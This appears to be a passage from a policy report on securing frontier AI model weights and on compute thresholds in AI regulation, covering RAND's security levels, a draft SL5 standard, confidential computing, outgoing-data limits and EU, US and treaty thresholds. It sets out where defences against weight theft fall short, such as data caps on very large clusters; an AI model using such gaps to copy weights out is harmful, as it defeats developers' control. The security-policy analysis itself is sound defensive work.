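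A thief also needs software to run the stolen weights. Public programs such as vLLM handle published designs, but a closed model may have parts that no public program supports. A thief with Nvidia or Huawei chips would also have to rewrite code made for other chips, such as Anthropic's code for Amazon's and Google's chips. A well-staffed government laboratory could probably do this, but a small criminal group might struggle.

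A stolen copy then starts to fall behind. If open-weight models stay two to ten months behind closed ones, anyone could download an equally good model within that time. A stolen copy of an unreleased model would keep its lead for longer.

To stay ahead, the thief has to steal again or improve the copy, and improving it takes a larger cluster. A thief with 10,000 H100e could match Cursor's further training of Kimi K2.5 in about three months. The improvement would probably be smaller than Cursor's, because a frontier developer has already done a lot of this training. The thief could also use the copy to train other models, with access to its full output probabilities, which closed models' interfaces don't provide.

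The incentive to steal weights may grow as stricter customer checks and better defences against distillation make it harder to get a model's capabilities through its interface. Anthropic expects this, according to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

### RAND's five security levels

Most discussion of weight security uses a scale from RAND's 2024 report. RAND interviewed about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and identified 38 attack vectors, or ways someone might gain access to a model's weights. They fall into nine categories, including software flaws, stolen credentials, physical access, compromised suppliers, and bribery or extortion of staff. RAND counts distillation as one of the 38.

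The experts then judged how likely each of five classes of attacker was to succeed with each vector against an average technology company. RAND defined a security level (SL) for each class.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Basic access controls, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
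| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Very restricted access, interfaces that make copying harder, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption during use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

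SL4 and SL5 differ partly in how much priority the attacker gives an operation. An attacker in the fourth class can run more than 100 operations a year, while the fifth class covers the handful that the strongest states care about most. Eight of the 38 attack vectors are probably out of reach for the first three classes but feasible for one or both of the state classes. A developer could therefore be very well protected against criminals but have no defence against some of the methods a government might use.

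A strong defence in one category doesn't make up for a gap in another. If a developer encrypts and guards its main copy of the weights but leaves a second copy on a less secure system, the weights are only as well protected as the second copy.

The lower levels are better supported than the higher ones, since RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. Their opinions on the highest levels ranged from the view that the SL3 measures would stop everyone to the view that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people could safely have access to the weights, and some insisted on a few dozen at most. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

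### What level 5 would require

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft of the SL5 requirements, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March. They work with the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from AI developers and specialists from government. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

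The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Its main defence is a network with no connection to the outside world. The network contains smaller "weight enclaves", the only places where machines may work directly with the protected weights. Each enclave must be in a single building and have a physical limit on how much data can leave. This limit should prevent theft even if the other defences fail.

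The buildings would resemble government facilities for secret intelligence. They would have shielding against stray radio signals, double sets of interlocking doors, no wireless devices and, where safety rules allow, no windows. Only people with the highest of five grades of clearance could enter without an escort, and even they could not enter alone.

Parts of this would slow research considerably. Researchers often write a few lines of code, run them on a model and immediately change them. The draft bans such interactive coding inside an enclave, where every program must pass tests and be digitally signed before it can run. Researchers who study a model's internal workings would also have to follow these rules, because they need direct access to its weights. The rest of the isolated network has looser rules, and AI systems there could run experimental code in confined environments.

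Training one model across several sites would be especially difficult. The corrections that chips exchange after each training step are about as large as the model, so a data limit that stops someone from sending out the weights would also stop the sites from exchanging corrections. The draft allows staff to carry larger transfers on encrypted storage devices. As a speculative example, it says sites doing reinforcement learning might synchronise this way once a day, but it acknowledges that training across sites may be infeasible.

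The effect on sales could be even larger, because a model that answers customers over the internet needs some connection to them. An isolated network can still support training and internal use. RAND wrote that developers would need new technology to serve the public at SL5. The draft's main example is a laboratory close to automating its own research, where a model may be worth more for internal work than for sale.

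The Task Force has tried to limit these burdens. In *Security*, a talk given ten months before the draft, Thiergart (2025) argued that separating information as strictly as government programmes often do would make AI companies uncompetitive, and that few engineers would agree to move to a remote data centre. The draft lets engineers work from offices in cities such as San Francisco if the offices meet the same building standards and connect through encrypted links. It leaves open whether such links can withstand a state attacker over long distances, and whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help.

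### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on RAND's scale. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment. The fullest account outside the newspaper is *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026).

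Anthropic disputed the description of the reviews and said RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. That is a reasonable objection to the exact rating, because an outside reviewer can't easily tell whether a company is slightly above or below level 3. Much of the difference lies in internal controls, such as who can reach the weights and how the company monitors them.

The objection doesn't affect the more important finding, that Anthropic is short of level 4. Anthropic said in its August risk report that its protections are meant to protect against criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state attackers who use previously unknown software flaws. It added that no frontier developer currently meets the higher bar of protecting against those attackers. RAND's level 3 covers insiders as well as criminals, so Anthropic's description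 is consistent with a rating at or just below 3.

The evidence on OpenAI is thinner, consisting mainly of the newspaper's sources, Rosen's judgement and the remark about the whole industry from Anthropic, a competitor. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the Financial Times in November that it treats protecting its technology, data and people "as a matter of national importance". OpenAI didn't specify in that statement which attackers it expects to withstand.

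Both companies have been strengthening their defences. Anthropic's August report lists controls that include limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access to weights, and a rule that only approved programs can run. The published version blacks out caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six, so outsiders can't judge how complete the protection is.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security push that began in April. Anthropic cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. It also temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It is unclear how far the reviews took these changes into account.

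Constantin reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA, appointed a former FBI agent as head of corporate security and put physical barriers around parts of its offices. Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies to watch for threats among its staff. The company said in its stock market listing filing that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more to try.

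The rating has changed little since May 2025, when Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards a solid SL3, while a few might have started on SL4 and others were much further behind. Her estimate was informal, so the comparison is rough. A company can also improve its security without moving up a level if its systems become harder to defend. Anthropic's risk report gives two reasons to expect that they will: the company keeps adding computing sites, and attackers' abilities are improving faster than defences.

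Higher security would also slow developers down while they compete with one another. Rosen said that the companies would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict staff access, which could slow the development of new models (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the government should require them to do more. A legal requirement would at least put the same burden on every American developer.

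The reported ratings cover only OpenAI and Anthropic. They say nothing about Google DeepMind, Meta or SpaceXAI.

### Whether anyone has stolen frontier weights

No theft of weights from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google appears to have been made public. The known leaks involve models that the developer had already shared with outsiders. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites Meta's first LLaMA model, which appeared online in March 2023 after Meta began giving it to researchers, and a model from the French company Mistral, which leaked in January 2024.

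In a more recent incident at Anthropic, contractors at data-labelling companies obtained an Anthropic API key and used models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which the key could access for about two weeks. Nobody took any weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic learned of the access in April 2026 and cut it off the same day, but the contractors could have kept using the models if they had copied the weights.

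The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that no theft has happened. RAND reports that the most advanced intruders usually go unnoticed for years, and several national security experts told it that the public never hears of the vast majority of major state operations. A government that had stolen a model would have good reason to use it quietly. But a thief who sold or published the weights would be hard to miss, so it is fairly safe to conclude that no current closed model is circulating openly.

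A duty to report thefts would make the public record more informative. In a June 2026 proposal for US law, Anthropic (2026) defined a "critical safety incident" to include the unauthorised removal of a model's weights.

### Weights on rented machines

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware, so the owners' staff can physically access the machines that hold the two companies' weights. One of these owners, SpaceX, rents hardware to Anthropic while developing a competing model.

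Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or on their way between sites, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can use them. Confidential computing is meant to protect them at that stage as well:

1. The chip's manufacturer builds in a secret key that identifies the chip.
2. When the chip starts, it records which software is running and signs the record with its key.
3. The developer checks the signature from a distance and sends the weights, or the key to decrypt them, only if it approves of both the chip and the software.
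4. The chip decrypts the weights inside protected memory and encrypts anything that leaves it.

If this works as intended, the hardware's owner runs the computer around the chip but sees only encrypted data. The owner can switch the machine off, but that doesn't give them a copy of the weights.

Current chips fall short of this. According to Thiergart and colleagues, memory protection and software checks on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend partly on a secure area in the computer's ordinary processor, which the AI chip doesn't control. Manufacturers' security guarantees also exclude physical attacks, which is a serious gap for a tenant because the landlord has physical access to the chips. Existing systems also can't rule out someone combining several permitted operations to extract data that none of them would reveal alone.

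Researchers have proposed better designs, such as Ascend-CC in 2024, which doesn't require the developer to trust the ordinary processor. But new security features take years to reach a finished chip, so they won't protect weights on hardware that chip owners have already installed.

Limits on outgoing data work in a different way. They make use of the fact that a model is very large and its answers are small. K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, while a token of English text takes up about four bytes. If a site needs to send out only text, its owner or tenant can cap the connection at roughly the rate of that text:

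time to send a full copy = size of the weights ÷ outgoing data limit

The limit in the table is just high enough for every chip to send 2,000 tokens a second, which is roughly vLLM's figure for K3 running in large batches on GB300s.

| Example cluster (H100e) | GB300s | Outgoing data limit | Time to send a 1.56-terabyte copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 | 3.2 megabytes per second | 5.6 days |
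| 10,000 | 4,000 | 32 megabytes per second | 13.5 hours |
| 100,000 | 40,000 | 320 megabytes per second | 81 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 400,000 | 3.2 gigabytes per second | 8 minutes |

A single limit on a site's outgoing traffic protects a small cluster much better than a large one. At a small site, copying out the weights would use all the permitted traffic for days and stop customers from getting answers, so the developer would have time to notice. A very large site has to allow so much traffic that the limit alone would delay a thief by only minutes. The developer would have to divide such a site into sections with their own limits and also monitor the total. Images and video need higher limits than text, which weakens the protection further.

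This may be one reason RAND's experts disagreed so much about the measure. Some thought it extremely useful and cheap, while others thought it ineffective and harmful to legitimate work, and both groups could be right about different sites.

A limit on the network also does little to stop someone who can carry equipment out of the building. Preventing that takes guards, cameras and entry rules, which the landlord often provides at a rented site. Under the draft SL5 standard, a landlord's technician without the highest clearance would need an escort at all times near the protected machines. Few landlords of ordinary data centres do this now. Anthropic's risk report notes that security varies among its computing providers.

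A commercial landlord has strong reasons not to steal a tenant's weights. SpaceX, for example, would risk losing billions of dollars a month in rent. The greater danger is probably a dishonest employee, an outsider who breaks into the landlord's systems, or a government that can compel the landlord to help. RAND warns that weights are much harder to protect in a country whose intelligence services use state power against companies within its borders.

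### Why methods are harder to protect than weights

A thief may also want a developer's methods, which RAND calls algorithmic insights. These include better network designs, training techniques and practical knowledge of what works at large scale. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026), Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues adapted the earlier RAND framework to cover these insights. They identify 44 attack vectors in nine categories and define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five classes of attacker as the earlier framework.

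Weights are a large file that few people need to read directly, so a developer can keep the copies in a few places and restrict what leaves them. A method is harder to protect because it can be a few lines of code, and it may also appear in documents, messages, experiment results and the memories of everyone who worked on it. Someone could pass it on in a short conversation or learn it by glancing at a screen, so limits on outgoing data that would delay copying the weights for days would not help.

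Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore base their framework on compartmentalisation, or dividing knowledge so that few people or systems hold a complete method. The first two levels mostly extend normal company security. ISL3 adds formal classification of secrets, separate network areas and checks for insider threats. At ISL4 and ISL5, a developer might need isolated buildings, intensive vetting, separate supply chains, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication.

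These measures disrupt research more directly than guarding a file does. Researchers often improve a model by combining ideas from different teams, and a team that can't see another's results may repeat its failed experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues let each developer decide which methods are worth this disruption to research.

Thefts of technical secrets are also easier to find in the public record than thefts of weights. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart cited a Chinese engineer at Google who had left with more than 500 documents about chip design. In September 2026, researchers at the security company Hacktron AI used Anthropic's Claude to reach OpenAI's private code during security testing, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). This doesn't show that they could have reached any weights, but private code can contain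 some of the methods competitors most want.

Some of this knowledge also moves legally, when researchers change jobs. When Meta offered researchers at rival companies very large pay packages, it was partly paying for what they had learned there, including which approaches had failed. Researchers keep that knowledge even if a contract forbids them to take documents.

Stolen methods are worth most to someone who already owns a large cluster. An owner of 16 H100e could run a stolen model, with the right chips or some compression, but could do little with a better method for training frontier models. For an owner of 100,000 H100e, a method that cuts the compute needed for training to one fifth is worth as much as another 400,000 H100e, which would cost about $12.8 billion. The owner could also use the method for every later model, until the rest of the field found something better.

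## Where to set compute thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, or a cluster size, above which legal duties apply. The thresholds now in force in the European Union and California are based on the compute used in a training run, so someone who bought the equivalent of a million H100 chips and only ran downloaded models on them would not reach either threshold.

### What a rule can count

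Rule-makers can base a threshold on five main measures. The ones they can count early are weak predictors of what a model will be able to do, and the most informative one is the last to become available.

| What the rule counts | When authorities can know it | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | At the sale or export | What the buyer will run, and who will rent the chips |
| Chips in one place | When the owner installs them | Whether the owner trains models or only runs them |
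| FLOP in a training run | From the developer's plan, then during the run | What the finished model can do |
| A developer's revenue or spending | At intervals, from its accounts | Which of its models need attention |
| A model's tested capability | Late in training or afterwards | What the tests failed to bring out |

Chip sales are the easiest to monitor because only a few factories make advanced AI chips. But a buyer of 10,000 H100-equivalents may use them to choose social media ads rather than to train frontier models. A rule that requires chip owners to file reports can also apply to the wrong company. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so Oracle and CoreWeave would have to report on chips that OpenAI uses.

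Tested capability is the closest measure of what a government cares about, but it can't be measured until there is a model to test. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that people often discover what a model can do only after the developer has trained or released it. A thief could have taken the weights by then. Training compute is a compromise. It is a less direct measure, but a developer has to plan a large run well in advance and so knows beforehand roughly how many FLOP it will take.

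A revenue or spending threshold helps spare small companies the paperwork, but revenue alone is a poor test. An earlier US federal draft applied only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. As *Congress moves at tech pace* noted, a well-funded lab with no revenue could have trained frontier models without any obligations under that draft.

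### Training thresholds in force

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), the developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and the machines that hold it.

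The notice is due within two weeks of the run crossing the threshold, or of the developer learning that it will. Crossing the threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk, which the developer can contest. The Commission can also designate a smaller model on other grounds, such as its number of users. Lighter duties, mainly documentation, start at roughly 10^23 FLOP under the Commission's 2025 guidelines.

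California and New York have set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more compute than that. They must publish a report on each such model when they release it and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

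An imprecise compute threshold does less harm in a reporting law like California's SB 53 than in a ban, because a developer included by mistake has to write some reports, and the state loses information if it leaves one out. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks for later policy, and treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the decisions California makes in implementing the law.

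### What the three federal bills would count

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills on frontier AI that were before the US Congress in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

The July 2026 text of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covered developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and sorted them into three tiers by company size. The amounts in the table cover the previous 36 months, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers listed above it.

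| Tier | Revenue | AI development spending | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report with each new model, report safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a risk plan, register, pay for a yearly audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed outside body to assess risks continuously |

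*Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that about five companies would fall in the top tier. The lowest tier has no revenue floor, which closes the gap in the earlier draft.

Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, including its treatment of state law. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new duties of the same kind on developers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from her office. By contrast, Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws.

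Hashim and colleagues describe the duties in the other two bills but give no compute figure for either. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model, based on tests by independent organisations. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone uses them, including the developer's own staff. Both bills therefore rely mainly on capability tests, though a law still needs some way to decide which models to test. The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, require companies to stay within bounds on the "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is an obvious input, so officials could presumably use this power to limit it without a new vote in Congress.

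### The revoked order and the export rules

The United States once required anyone who acquired a cluster able to do more than 10^20 operations per second in one data centre to report its location and total computing power. This rule came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which also required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations, how they protected the weights, and what their safety tests found. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the training threshold was 10^23 operations.

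Reaching 10^20 operations per second takes about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit speed, or about 100,000 at 16-bit. Hardly any cluster was that large in 2023, but Colossus 2 now exceeds the order's threshold many times over. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. An earlier U.S. Senate bill, S. 5616, used the same figure to define a "covered data center".

Export controls apply to chip sales directly, but the main American rule, from October 2023, sets its threshold per chip, regardless of how many the customer buys. The threshold is based on "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. A chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence for China. The H100 scores about 15,800, but Nvidia's H20 scores about 2,400, so Chinese companies could buy it in any quantity. The rule held back training more than inference, since 24 H20s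 have enough memory to run Kimi K3. In April 2025 the US government began requiring licences for the H20 as well, because of its fast memory and interconnects. It has changed its policy on particular chips several times since, so exporters need the current list.

A draft U.S. House bill (2026) would have the Commerce Department set an export policy for AI hardware and revisit it at least once a year. The policy would also cover remote access, which matters because a foreign developer can rent chips it couldn't import.

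In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted published weights. In May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

### A limit of 16 H100e

The strictest detailed proposal comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which holds that AI much smarter than people would probably cause human extinction if developers built it with current methods. Under their draft treaty, led by the United States and China, anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100e would have to keep it in a declared facility open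 to inspectors. The treaty would also limit training runs:

- Up to 10^22 FLOP, a developer needs no permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run, and either can refuse.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, the treaty bans training.
- For models that existed before the treaty, it bans further training above 10^23 FLOP.

The ban proposed by Scher and colleagues would start at less than a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. They chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better methods will let developers do more with the same compute.

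The cluster limit follows from the training limits. With 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, 16 H100s need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. An owner outside the monitored sites could therefore do small runs easily, but a banned run would take too long to be practical. The limit would affect few hobbyists, because 16 H100s cost about $500,000.

A lower limit would also be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think governments can easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Even so, they say the limit may have to drop to 8 H100e.

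The draft also counts memory, which catches some clusters that a count of H100e would miss. Its memory limit is 1.28 terabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. Sixteen H200s have the same arithmetic speed as 16 H100s but 2.26 terabytes of memory, so they would have to go into a monitored facility. So would the 24 H20s, although they count as fewer than four H100e.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty has major drawbacks. It would mean giving up useful AI, hurt companies and investors, and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. It would also restrict research, because more efficient methods would otherwise make the limit ineffective. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, a limit that starts at 16 H100e would have to fall to about 5 after one year and to less than 1 after three. Scher and colleagues say that the political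 will for such a treaty does not yet exist. Whether the treaty is worth its drawbacks depends on how likely one thinks the catastrophe is, and experts disagree widely about that.

### Which rules catch which cluster

The next table applies the rules to the example clusters and shows how long each would take to cross a training threshold at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation. Training at 8-bit precision could cut these times by up to half.

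| Example cluster (H100e) | Report on acquisition, 2023 US order (revoked) | EU line, 10^25 | California and New York line, 10^26 | Monitored facility, Scher and colleagues' draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | No | 50 years | 500 years | Only if its memory exceeds 1.28 terabytes |
| 1,000 | No | 9.5 months | 8 years | Yes |
| 10,000 | No | 29 days | 9.5 months | Yes |
| 100,000 | Yes, at 8-bit speed | 3 days | 29 days | Yes |
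| 1,000,000 | Yes | 7 hours | 3 days | Yes |

None of the European or state thresholds requires a report when someone buys a cluster, but the 2023 order would have required one from the owners of the two largest clusters.

An owner of 1,000 H100e could cross the European threshold only with a training run close to the longest that makes economic sense. An owner of 10,000 H100e would need a similarly long run to cross the American threshold. In an ordinary 90-day run, that owner would use about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to require notifying the European Commission but not enough for SB 53 to apply. An owner of 100,000 H100e would cross both thresholds within a month.

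California requires a public report at a model's release only if the model was trained with more than 10^26 operations. The European duties apply to developers that put a model on the European market, wherever they trained it. A government that trained a model in its own country for its own use would probably fall outside all of these laws.

The FRONTIER Act's spending tiers would further separate the largest clusters. The July text counts development spending whether or not a company records it as an investment, so chips bought for training would probably count. A cluster of 10,000 H100e costs about $320 million, well under the middle tier's $1 billion threshold. A cluster of 100,000 H100e costs enough for the middle tier, and a cluster of one million costs enough for the top tier. Both tiers also require revenue, so an owner with none would stay in the lowest tier regardless of spending.

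Owners of all five clusters can run a capable open-weight model today without crossing any compute threshold, because the thresholds in force apply to training. The smallest cluster could do so even under Scher and colleagues' draft, because its sixteen H100s are exactly at the draft's limit. It can hold Qwen3-235B or a compressed Kimi K3. Larger clusters could still run existing models under the draft, but only in monitored facilities.

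The training thresholds may also miss the developers of these open-weight models. If Moonshot trained K3 on as much text as Kimi K2, pretraining took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold and about a tenth of the American threshold of 10^26. Reinforcement learning would add to that total, perhaps pushing it over the European threshold but probably not the American one. A regulator who relied only on the American threshold could therefore overlook a model that anyone can download and that was only months behind the best closed models at its release.

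### Why regulators use training compute

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the best first filter available. More compute generally gives a more capable model, which can do more harm if someone misuses it or it fails. A developer can easily calculate training compute before or after the run, and the company that supplies the chips can check the figure from chip-hours without seeing the developer's data or code. Evading a threshold by using less compute is also hard, because that usually makes the model worse.

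Training runs that use more compute also cost more, so a compute threshold places the duties on companies that can afford them. At $1.50 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $100 million and one of 10^25 FLOP costs about $10 million. Writing a safety report adds little to either cost.

Belfield argues that a regulator with a small staff could examine every frontier run, because few companies can do them and each does only one or two a year. The government could also use chips as a bargaining tool. Belfield suggests letting only companies that accept oversight build up very large clusters, which would tie chip purchases to the later duties.

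Training compute is easier to measure inside a company than outside it. Epoch AI's more speculative estimates for closed models can be off by a factor of 30. GPT-5 probably took about a fifth of Grok 4's compute, or roughly 10^26 FLOP, so an outsider can't tell whether it crosses the American threshold. A regulator needs legal access to the records of the developer or its cloud provider, or it has to rely on the developer's honesty.

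### Why a fixed line loses its meaning

GPT-5 and Grok 4 also illustrate how loosely compute tracks capability. They performed about equally well, but Grok 4 used about five times the compute set by the American threshold, while GPT-5 was close to the threshold. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the AI researcher Sara Hooker argued more generally that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing, and that thresholds could soon be out of date.

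Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges what thresholds are for. They think crossing one should lead to a notice and a closer look, including capability tests, and that regulators should use the results to determine which safeguards the developer needs. This is a good answer for models above the threshold, but a dangerous model below it could go unnoticed because nobody would take that closer look. Separate rules for risky fields can help, such as the 2023 order's lower threshold for biological models.

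Any fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given result falls by two-thirds each year, then in three years a model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP will match one that takes 2.7 × 10^26 today. *The Closing Window* rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, because published methods can't be made secret again. If cheap models come close to the best ones, as "Meek Models" argues, training compute will also become a worse indicator of capability.

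Regulators could lower the threshold as methods improve, but they would then have to oversee far more developers. Heim and Koessler also see reasons to raise it, since experience may show that models of a certain size are harmless, and cheaper compute brings smaller companies above the threshold. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, officials could only raise the compute threshold, even though they would have to take better algorithms into account. Congress would have to pass another law to lower it.

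A threshold that covers only the leaders is still useful as an early warning, because new capabilities usually reach smaller developers later. If the leaders' reports reveal a dangerous skill, the government has one to several years before an owner of 1,000 H100e can train a model with the same skill, depending on how fast methods improve.

In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended leaving training after the main run out of the compute count. Fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of. Measuring compute again after every small change would also have been impractical. But they noted that such training and similar improvements could help a model as much as using 5 to 20 times the original training compute.

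Since then, later training has come to take a much larger share of compute. Cursor put about 85% of Composer 2.5's compute into further training of an open-weight model. The total is about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, well over the EU threshold, but the model would fall well under it if only Moonshot's original pretraining counted, at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The AI Act's recitals count fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, and the July text of the FRONTIER Act counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Including later training now looks like the better choice.

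Counting all training compute still doesn't help much with distillation. Training Kimi K2.5 on 400 billion tokens of a stronger model's answers would take about 7.7 × 10^22 FLOP. That would add little more than 1% to its total training compute, even if the model became much more capable as a result. Scher and colleagues' draft would not ban such a run but would require inspectors' approval.

Ansari (2026) finds in *Beyond Training* that the EU and US thresholds, like Britain's voluntary approach, do not count the compute spent on running a model. A developer can get more capability from a model by letting it reason longer or make many attempts. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in one that uses much more compute per answer.

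*The Closing Window* offers a partial reply. If reaching a dangerous level of capability takes a lot of inference, only the owner of a large cluster can do it, and a government that monitors large clusters would notice. This works with a rule that limits cluster size, like Scher and colleagues', but the European and state laws set no such limit. Developers could also get around a limit on cluster size if they learn to spread training over many small clusters.

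### How many models cross each line

Whether thresholds cover only a few developers depends on the date. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gave a middle projection of about 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, 30 a year later, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. More than 100 of the 235 would also exceed 10^27 FLOP.

Epoch AI's projections of how many models will exceed 10^26 FLOP of training compute vary widely. Its low scenario, in which investment levels off and only one or two developers continue the largest training runs, has 10 such models by the start of 2027 and 61 by 2030. Its high scenario, with a trillion-dollar cluster by 2030, has 80 and 528 by the same dates.

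So far, outsiders can identify many fewer models. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP stops in mid-2025 and has 33 entries, and another 22 models might belong on it. Only two of the 33 are above 10^26 FLOP, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. Later estimates also put Grok 4 and GPT-4.5 above 10^26, and GPT-6 Astra is almost certainly above it too. That makes five models, compared with a projection of about 30 for January 2027.

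Part of the gap exists because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have released many models since mid-2025 and seldom publish their compute, so five is a minimum. Part of the gap may also be real, since a better model doesn't always take a larger training run, as GPT-5 showed. The true number could well be closer to the low scenario than to the middle one, but nobody can tell from public figures.

A regulator might also count more models than Epoch AI does. Epoch AI treats DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because R1 came from further training of V3. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a developer has to publish a new report whenever it releases a substantially modified model. Epoch AI also leaves out models that aren't notable, which makes little difference near the frontier but a large difference at lower compute levels. By May 2025 there were at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP, about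 half of them notable.

A regulator's workload depends on the number of developers as well as the number of models. Even if 235 models pass 10^26 FLOP by 2030, a few large companies may have made many of them, and a regulator can examine a company's safety methods once for several models. An advantage of the FRONTIER Act's tiers is that they reserve the most expensive duties for the biggest spenders, even as the number of models grows.

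10^25 FLOP currently seems the better threshold for a duty to report. It gives regulators a chance of hearing about models like K3 and Composer 2.5, and a report costs little compared with a $10 million training run. A ban or licensing requirement at that level would be much harder to justify, since it would cover dozens of models that people have used for years without a catastrophe.

### Rules for what thresholds miss

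A training threshold does nothing about someone who obtains a finished model. Four other kinds of rule deal with parts of that gap.

Security rules make theft harder. Both the AI Act and the July text of the FRONTIER Act use a compute threshold to decide who must protect their weights, and the FRONTIER Act also requires developers to report the theft of a frontier model's weights. Such rules matter most for the strongest closed models. They would affect what a state with a cluster can obtain only if they raised developers' security well above its current level.

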